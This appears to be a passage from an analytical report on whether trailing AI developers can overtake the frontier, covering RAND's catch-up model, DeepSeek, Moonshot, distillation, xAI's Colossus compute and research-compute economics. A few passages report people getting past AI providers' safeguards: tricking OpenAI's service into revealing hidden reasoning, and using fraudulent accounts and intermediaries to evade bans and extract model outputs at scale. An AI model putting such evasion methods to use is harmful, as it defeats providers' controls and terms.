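OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, describes both of RAND's slower loops as part of the company's strategy. Friar (2026) wrote in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that better products bring more demand, usage and learning, which help OpenAI improve its whole system. Friar added in *The work now within reach* that revenue from growing use pays for the next round of research and infrastructure. According to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*, OpenAI's compute grew about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, and its revenue tripled in a year to $20 billion.

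Those figures fit a reinvestment loop, but they don't measure its strength. More chips may have brought in more revenue, or investors may have paid for chips because they expected revenue later. In RAND's model, a bloc's income determines how much hardware it can add, but a real company can also raise money against future income. A follower with convincing prospects can therefore add hardware before it earns as much as the leader.

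The loop can also hurt a company. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled between early 2026 and the middle of the year, reaching $11.6 billion (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). But Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, and it needs yearly revenue of a similar size to recoup that. Its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Even if many of them left for a rival with better AI, Anthropic would still owe the money for the compute.

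Deployment has another drawback for the leader. Forethought observes that when a company sells access to its AI, others can train their models on the outputs. Wide deployment then helps followers as well as the leader improve their AI, but in Sytsma's RAND model, the follower's rate of catch-up doesn't depend on how much the leader deploys.

Forethought also describes how reinvestment could make a company's lead last. The first company to automate its research might use a few months of rapid progress to buy most of the world's AI compute. The money could come from investors attracted by its demonstrations, or from earning more per chip with better algorithms. Its lead in chips could then outlast its lead in algorithms. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that such a company could go on to outgrow the rest of the world economy.

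### Why the follower never passes

No run of RAND's model can end with the follower ahead. Suppose the technology gap shrinks to zero while the leader still deploys more AI. The term λx × x is then zero, but β × z is positive, so the gap opens again. Similarly, any remaining lead in technology reopens the deployment gap, and a lead in income reopens the hardware gap. If every gap were zero, nothing would change. All the gaps start at zero or above and β, ρ and μ are never negative, so a gap can close but cannot change sign. Even the follower's strongest measures only weaken these effects.

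The simulation compares cases where the leader stays ahead with cases where the other bloc catches up. It does not estimate the probability of overtaking, because the two blocs follow the same rules and differ only in that one starts ahead.

Sytsma acknowledges that the model treats innovation as predictable and leaves out sudden breakthroughs. The model could be extended to include a shock larger than the gap between leader and follower. Suppose hardware is plentiful, λx and λz are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.4, and the leader deploys 1.65 times as much AI as the follower. The follower then makes a discovery that puts its technology ahead.

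| Follower's technology after the discovery, compared with the leader's | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 1.35 times as good | The old leader regains first place in technology after about 21 months |
| 1.82 times as good | The follower stays ahead, and also passes the leader in deployment after about three years |

With these invented numbers, a follower keeps its new lead only if its advantage in technology is larger than its disadvantage in deployment. A small company with a better model but few users could overtake the leader and then lose first place, because the former leader learns more from its customers.

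The model could also include better research by the follower. RAND's full equation for the technology gap has a separate term for an advantage in innovation, but that term can only favour the leader, and it starts to fade after two years at most. Suppose instead that the follower's research reduces the gap by an amount c every year, without fading. If λx is 0.25 and the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good, the gap would otherwise widen by 0.1 a year, so c has to be more than 0.1 for the follower to catch up. If c is 0.2 and neither side learns from deployment, the follower overtakes the leader after almost three years. If both do learn from deployment, β is 0.4 and the leader deploys 1.65 times as much, the leader's extra learning cancels all of that 0.2 at the start, and the gap grows.

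A new technology could remove this benefit of experience. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon describe how a lagging country can get ahead this way. Their historical example is the Netherlands, which led in shipping, banking and trade in the eighteenth century and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. Dutch income per head was about 1.5 times Britain's in 1700, but Britain was ahead by 1820.

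In their model, everything a firm learns benefits all the other firms in its country equally, so no single firm has a reason to accept the new method's poor early results, even if the whole country would gain by switching. An AI company keeps much of what it learns to itself, at least for a while. A leading developer therefore has more reason than those firms to accept poor early results from a new approach before a smaller rival has mastered it.

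## DeepSeek, Moonshot and learning from the leader's models

An AI company can keep its methods secret, but it usually sells access to the models it builds with them, and a rival may be able to buy that access. Suppose the leader trains a model, M1, which helps it build M2, which helps it build M3. If the leader then sells access to M3, a follower can use it to build M4 without having paid to develop M1, M2 or M3. The follower would have spent far less and could still overtake the leader. On this argument, recursive self-improvement gives the leader little protection, because rivals can buy access to the best model it produces.

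Overtaking also depends on time, though, and the leader has M3 first. Say the leader finishes M3 in January and starts selling it in April, and building M4 with M3's help takes six months. The leader then has M4 in July and the follower has it in October. To overtake, the follower would have to do the six months' work in less than three, perhaps by buying more chips with the money it saved.

Renting M3 also gives the follower less than owning it would. The follower can use M3 to write code and plan experiments, but doesn't get its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Without them, the follower can't continue training from where the leader stopped, and first has to build its own model about as good as M3.

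The leader can make this harder by keeping its best model for its own researchers and selling weaker models, models good at only one narrow task, or finished products made with AI. It can also limit how much any customer may use a model, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of computation. But a withheld model earns no revenue from customers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that selling direct access to models is too basic a product for any leading developer to give up soon.

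In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to trusted cyber defenders, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released a model that was also strong at building cyberattacks, with weights anyone could download. It is hard to tell from this case whether secrecy slows rivals, because Anthropic had opened Mythos to the public in June, according to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in cyber ability in April.

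Even if the leader never sells a model, someone could steal its weights. A thief with M3's weights could run the model without the leader's limits and train it further, so keeping a model internal protects a lead only if the company's security is good.

The thief would still need chips. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's research compute and draws level by stealing everything else the leader has. If λ is 0.6 and their research productivity is equal, the follower's k is only a quarter of the leader's. A year later it is nine months behind again, unless it keeps stealing or learns from the leader in some other way.

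### What DeepSeek's R1 matched

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, is the best-known fast follower. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and let anyone download the weights. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and released the full o1 on 5 December. R1 came 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version.

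On AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. But OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, with scores of about 97% and 88% on the same tests. DeepSeek had therefore not caught up with OpenAI if unreleased models are counted.

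Still, R1 was closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had been. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined four benchmarks into one score. V3 got 94.1 in December 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then seven months old, got 95.5. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, also found that the gap between downloadable and closed models was smallest around the release of R1.

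One likely reason is that training models to reason was new, and nobody had yet spent much on it. Amodei argued at the time that several companies could make good reasoning models, but only until the leaders scaled the method up. Knowing that something works also makes it easier to reproduce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

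### How DeepSeek made R1, and what it cost

DeepSeek published its method. It took V3's base model, which had not yet been trained to answer users, and gave it mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used no worked examples of reasoning, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. R1 itself also learned from a few thousand worked examples at the start and about 800,000 later, mostly written by DeepSeek's own models.

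Many news reports gave R1's cost as less than $6 million. The number comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, which multiplies 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. That figure covers V3's final training but not salaries or, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

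The omitted costs matter more for overtaking than the final training run. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which he valued at about $1 billion. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from American AI companies' spending. Epoch AI found that other Chinese developers, such as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai's name in China), also use much more compute for experiments than for final training.

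R1 does seem to have been efficient to train. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that it took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If both estimates are about right, DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance with a tenth of the training compute.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting some of that efficiency by distillation. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek allegedly tricked OpenAI's service into revealing the model's reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from users. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. It acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and included pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

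The R1-Zero experiment makes it unlikely that copied reasoning was essential, because reinforcement learning produced most of the gain by itself. But the experiment cannot rule out that V3, the model it started from, benefited from OpenAI's models.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, was the follower closest to the frontier in 2026. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. Those companies also keep some of the revenue and see how people use the model, which leaves Moonshot with less money and usage data for improving its models.

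On 23 October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further training and the same size, about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot therefore improved its model substantially in about three months without a new pretraining run.

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 all had 53. On this index, a much smaller developer had overtaken the best public models of OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic's. Nobody outside the companies could compare their unreleased models.

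By 4 December K3.1 Pro had fallen 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from time to time, so part of the change may come from the index rather than the models.

None of these followers has led overall. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November.

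### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Raschka took K3.1 Pro's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The score was 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September.

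The measured lag depends on the end date. By this method, Moonshot was 52 days behind when it started selling access to K3.1 Pro and 64 days behind when the weights came out on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day each day since. A follower's lag falls when it releases a better model and then rises until the next one, so measuring only on release days makes followers look closer than they usually are. On their release days, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

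In cybersecurity the lag is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a version of Epoch's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require many steps in a row, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it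 considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and about seven months in September 2026 on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photos. For Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, the lag on the general index averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

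Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers trail the leader. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models for tests they have seen. Lambert thinks Chinese companies do this more than American ones, because good scores bring them attention.

### Lags behind models that nobody outside has seen

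All these figures compare followers with models that the leaders had already released, or at least shown to outside testers. But a leader may use a model for its own research before releasing it. Suppose a leader uses each new model internally for four months before release, while a follower releases its own after one month. If the follower's public model appears three months after the leader's equivalent, the leader reached that level six months before the follower.

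Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months before it opened Mythos to the public, and it must have had the model for some time before the announcement. A small developer has more reason to release quickly because it needs customers and attention.

For recursive self-improvement, the lag that matters is the one behind the leader's best internal model, because the leader's researchers work with that model. If an unreleased model speeds up its developer's research enough, the leader may prefer to use its chips for research and sell an older model. The lag behind public models could then stay at three months while the lag behind internal models grew.

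### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of building their AI largely by distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They used networks of intermediaries to get around regional bans, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers to save money. The agencies also alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation to train both V3 and R1.

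Distillation is not illegal, and American companies use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met US officials in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

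An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude. DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with it, Moonshot 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. Lambert considers DeepSeek's number too small to have had much effect. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. Neither company's total includes anything it took from other American models.

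Epoch's index allows a rough check on the size of the effect. Epoch AI says many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Each doubling of training compute is worth about 4.5 points on the index, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good algorithms should be about 15 points behind. The measured gap in early 2026 was eight points, so the followers must have made up the other seven somehow, which is equivalent to using their compute about three times as efficiently as the leaders.

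Distillation could account for all of that. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer use several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. But better algorithms or copied methods could produce the same seven points, and the followers' training compute may be more than a tenth of the leaders'. The calculation is therefore consistent with the American official's view but doesn't rule out the other one.

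Z.ai provides more direct evidence. The company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, distillation was important to Z.ai's model development.

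### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A follower that only copies the leader's answers should end up no better than the leader. DeepSeek's own experiments fit this. It used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
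| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

No student reached R1's level, and smaller students did worse, but distillation was still a very good way to get close. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning, without distillation, scored only 47% on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

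Other experiments show that a student model can sometimes do better than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its teacher. GPT-4 already had the relevant abilities from pretraining, so training on the weak teacher's answers only had to bring them out. A follower could benefit in the same way if its base model were better than the leader's, but then it would already be ahead in pretraining, the most expensive part of the work.

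A student model can also outperform its teachers by combining what they know. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it consistently chose the moves it predicted were most likely, it played at about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so the model could learn the better move that most of them would find. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain, probably because their games were less varied.

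American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying the best abilities of several companies' models. A model trained on the outputs of Claude, GPT and Gemini might become better overall than any one of them, if each is strong where the others are weak. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model, and it would not help with problems that all three models fail.

Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the company's larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier in a similar way. The main obstacle is that the best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and a follower can't replace them with another model's answers.

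Distillation can still indirectly help a follower overtake the leader. A developer that gets most of the way to the frontier with little compute can use the rest of its compute on new ideas, and needs a smaller discovery to go ahead. Epoch AI thinks that, of these routes, only a follower's own innovation can take it past the frontier, and that developers with more compute are probably better placed to innovate.

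### What the chip rule may do to Moonshot

A follower needs chips both for its own innovation and for reinforcement learning. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has restricted their access to large amounts of this computing power by requiring licences.

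Moonshot depends heavily on overseas rentals. According to The Business Times, people familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expected the time between major releases to rise from six months to a year or more if it lost those rentals entirely. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until mid-2027, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

If Moonshot released nothing better than K3.1 Pro before 1 July 2027, its lag by Raschka's method would grow from three months to ten. Smaller updates could keep the lag shorter, as K3.1 Pro did after K3. Z.ai did something similar while GLM-5.5 was delayed, releasing GLM-5.4. That model has 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.ai, a new design that lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size.

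## xAI and the purchase of compute

DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the frontier with far fewer chips than the leaders. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, instead spent billions of dollars on chips before it had many customers. The company now belongs to Musk's rocket firm SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI.

### How fast Colossus grew

In 2024 xAI trained its model Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, which it rented from Oracle. Meanwhile it was building its own data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, and it says the first phase took 122 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 100,000 chips were running there in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that no other AI site had as much computing power until June 2025, when a site Amazon had built for Anthropic passed it.

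xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the construction with satellite images and company filings. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
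| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

xAI went from bare land to more than a million H100-equivalents in under 16 months. To get electricity quickly, it put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

Even this was slower than Epoch AI's earlier forecast of 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026. In September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 still has more computing power, because Amazon's chips do less arithmetic per megawatt than Nvidia's newest ones.

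### What the chips bought

xAI had the largest site but less total compute than OpenAI, which spreads its work over many rented data centres. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 384,000 H100-equivalents and xAI had about 203,000. A year later, OpenAI had 1.74 million and xAI had 635,000. xAI tripled its compute over that year but went from having 53% as much as OpenAI to 36%.

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Colossus 1 by then had ten times as many chips as xAI had used for Grok 2. At 4.5 points per doubling, ten times the training compute is worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Better algorithms alone would take about two years to add that much, if efficiency triples each year. xAI had released Grok 2 only six months earlier.

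An early version of Grok 3 entered Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, in first place. It held or shared that place for about five weeks, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. But OpenAI's o3, which was still unreleased, had scored about 88% on GPQA Diamond, while xAI's best published score for Grok 3 was about 85%.

Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025. Artificial Analysis gave it 73 points on its Intelligence Index, against 70 for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it led for 29 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5. Again the unreleased models were better, at least in mathematics. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later. No public model, including Grok 4, had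 scored high enough for bronze.

Compute therefore let xAI match the best public models within two years of its founding, and take first place on particular rankings for four or five weeks at a time. It didn't let xAI overtake the leader in the full sense, which counts unreleased models.

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic led Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in September, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, and no xAI model took first place in October or November. Slower growth in compute explains only a little of why xAI fell behind. If its training compute fell relative to OpenAI's as much as its total compute did in 2025, xAI lost about 2.5 points as a result. Any loss beyond that must have come from other factors, such as algorithms, data, staff or how xAI used its chips.

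Few companies could repeat xAI's entry today. Colossus 1, which cost about $6 billion in 2024, brought xAI to half of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's compute will probably grow three- to fourfold in 2026. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, a newcomer would have to spend roughly $85 billion to $110 billion to have half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2026.

### Renting Colossus to rivals

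In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for another 110,000 chips, and a start-up called Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool and now develops models with xAI.

Epoch AI estimates the compute at the two Colossus sites at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Excluding Colossus 1 and Google's chips leaves a little over 800,000, some of which Anthropic and Reflection use. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026, xAI will have about a tenth as much as OpenAI until the next part of Colossus 2 opens.

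The rents help explain why SpaceX rented out so many chips. Google is paying about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, assuming the chips it rents are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 under contracts from 2025, though the terms may differ. At $4.50 an hour, keeping 100,000 H100-equivalents for its own research would cost xAI almost $4 billion a year in lost rent. A follower whose research is less productive than the leader's can earn more by renting chips to the leader than by using them, and the leader then does more research.

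### How fast compute is growing and who has it

A follower that wants to overtake the leader by buying compute has to buy from the same suppliers. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold.

The new figure is lower than Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues used. Epoch estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The new figure covers only new chips, while the older one covers all chips in use, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. A separate estimate from November put the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Growth has still been faster than projected in AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others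 published in 2025. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. The table gives those estimates, with xAI's raised slightly to match a later revision. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation worldwide.

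| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

The five companies together had about 38% of the world's AI compute. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only 12 million chips were in operation, and the companies' share was about half. The rest of the compute ran other companies' models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else.

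Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. A smaller developer can also rent, so it doesn't need $36 billion for a data centre, but the company it rents from may also be a competitor.

Compute use is becoming more concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year instead, which is the newer figure, their share would double in about 19 months and reach 80% in a little over three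 years.

Scarcity hurts smaller developers most while the leaders are still increasing their share of the world's compute. During that period, smaller developers have to bid against the leaders for a limited supply, and the price of renting chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Afterwards, the leaders can't grow much faster than the chip industry, but a developer with 4% of the world's compute could still double its share every year for a while if someone paid for it.

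### Chips for customers and chips for research

In the growth law, a developer's speed depends on its research compute, so total compute is only part of what matters for overtaking. Based on reports on OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on computing for customers and $5 billion on research and training, which is almost three quarters of the total. In 2025 the split was roughly even.

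If xAI had served no customers and used every chip for research, it would have had about 72% of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2024 and 73% at the end of 2025. The ratio barely changed because OpenAI's chip stock grew faster than xAI's, but OpenAI also devoted a growing share of its chips to customers, which almost exactly offset the difference. With 73% of OpenAI's research compute and a λ of 0.6, xAI would have needed about 1.2 times OpenAI's research productivity to progress as fast.

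Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the training runs that produced released models. The largest run, GPT-4.5's, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. The other 90% covered experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, though it is often described as spending on experiments alone. The $5 billion figure is uncertain because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and because Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of the costs over.

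Two Chinese developers have since published better figures because they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million of research compute and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. If most of a model's cost is finding out what works, a follower that can learn this from the leader should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. Only MiniMax fits this prediction, and much of its higher share comes from a single video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is probably a little too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also subtract the research behind those models.

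### Half the chips and equal research

A developer with half the leader's compute can have equal research compute if it serves few enough customers:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Total H100-equivalents | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Serving customers | 1,200,000 (60%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Research | 800,000 (40%) | 800,000 (80%) |

With equal research productivity, the leader and the follower have the same k in the growth law. The follower is no longer at a disadvantage in research, but it would still have to be better at research than the leader to overtake it.

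A developer can use revenue from customers to buy more chips. OpenAI's figures for 2024 imply that it earned about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for customers. Suppose this ratio holds for both developers and an H100-equivalent costs $1.50 an hour, or about $13,000 a year. Revenue from the leader's 1.2 million customer chips then covers the cost of those chips and of another 1.2 million. That is enough to fund all 800,000 of its research chips and add 400,000 new ones. If the leader divides the new chips between research and customers in the same proportion as before, its research compute rises by 20%.

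The follower's customers pay for the 200,000 chips that serve them and for 200,000 of its research chips. Investors have to pay for the remaining 600,000, at almost $8 billion a year, just to keep the company where it is. To match the leader's extra 160,000 research chips, they would have to pay a total of about $10 billion a year. I have left out salaries, which would make both companies' finances worse.

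The follower's advantage lasts as long as its investors are willing to pay for it, which may be a long time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading developers also rely more on investors' expectations than on current revenue for financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looked at Anthropic's construction plans and concluded that money is unlikely to be the first thing that limits growth in frontier compute. But both observations concern companies already at or near the front. A follower has to persuade investors that it will get there, and each release that falls short makes this harder. SpaceX found another source of money by renting out chips, but this let its rivals use them.

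### Whether experiments limit automated research

How much research compute matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a lack of it. Optimists expect AI researchers to get far more out of each experiment, while sceptics expect them mostly to wait for results. Whitfill and Wu used companies' past responses to prices to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Their first model, which counts raw compute, gave 2.58, supporting the optimists, but their second, which counts experiments near the size of the largest models, gave about zero, supporting the sceptics.

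An example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose a company keeps 100 researchers for several years while chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, and its research compute and largest training run both grow 100-fold. Measured in raw compute, the price fell tenfold and the quantity rose 100-fold, which gives an elasticity of 2. But a full-scale experiment now takes 100 times as much compute, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher, apparently because it couldn't do without them, so the elasticity measured in full-scale experiments is zero.

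The disagreement is therefore about whether a test on a small model is still as informative as it was ten years ago. If it is, raw compute is the right input, but if tests have to grow with the models, the right input is the number of tests near full scale.

Whitfill and Wu tried several variations. Leaving out 2024, when AI might already have been helping with research, made little difference, and nor did using only DeepMind, whose wage data are the best. The first model's elasticity fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating chip prices. They describe the 0.89 result as similar to the others, but an elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of compute eventually stops progress however many researchers there are. The second model's estimates stayed close to zero or below it. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so they read those estimates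 as zero.

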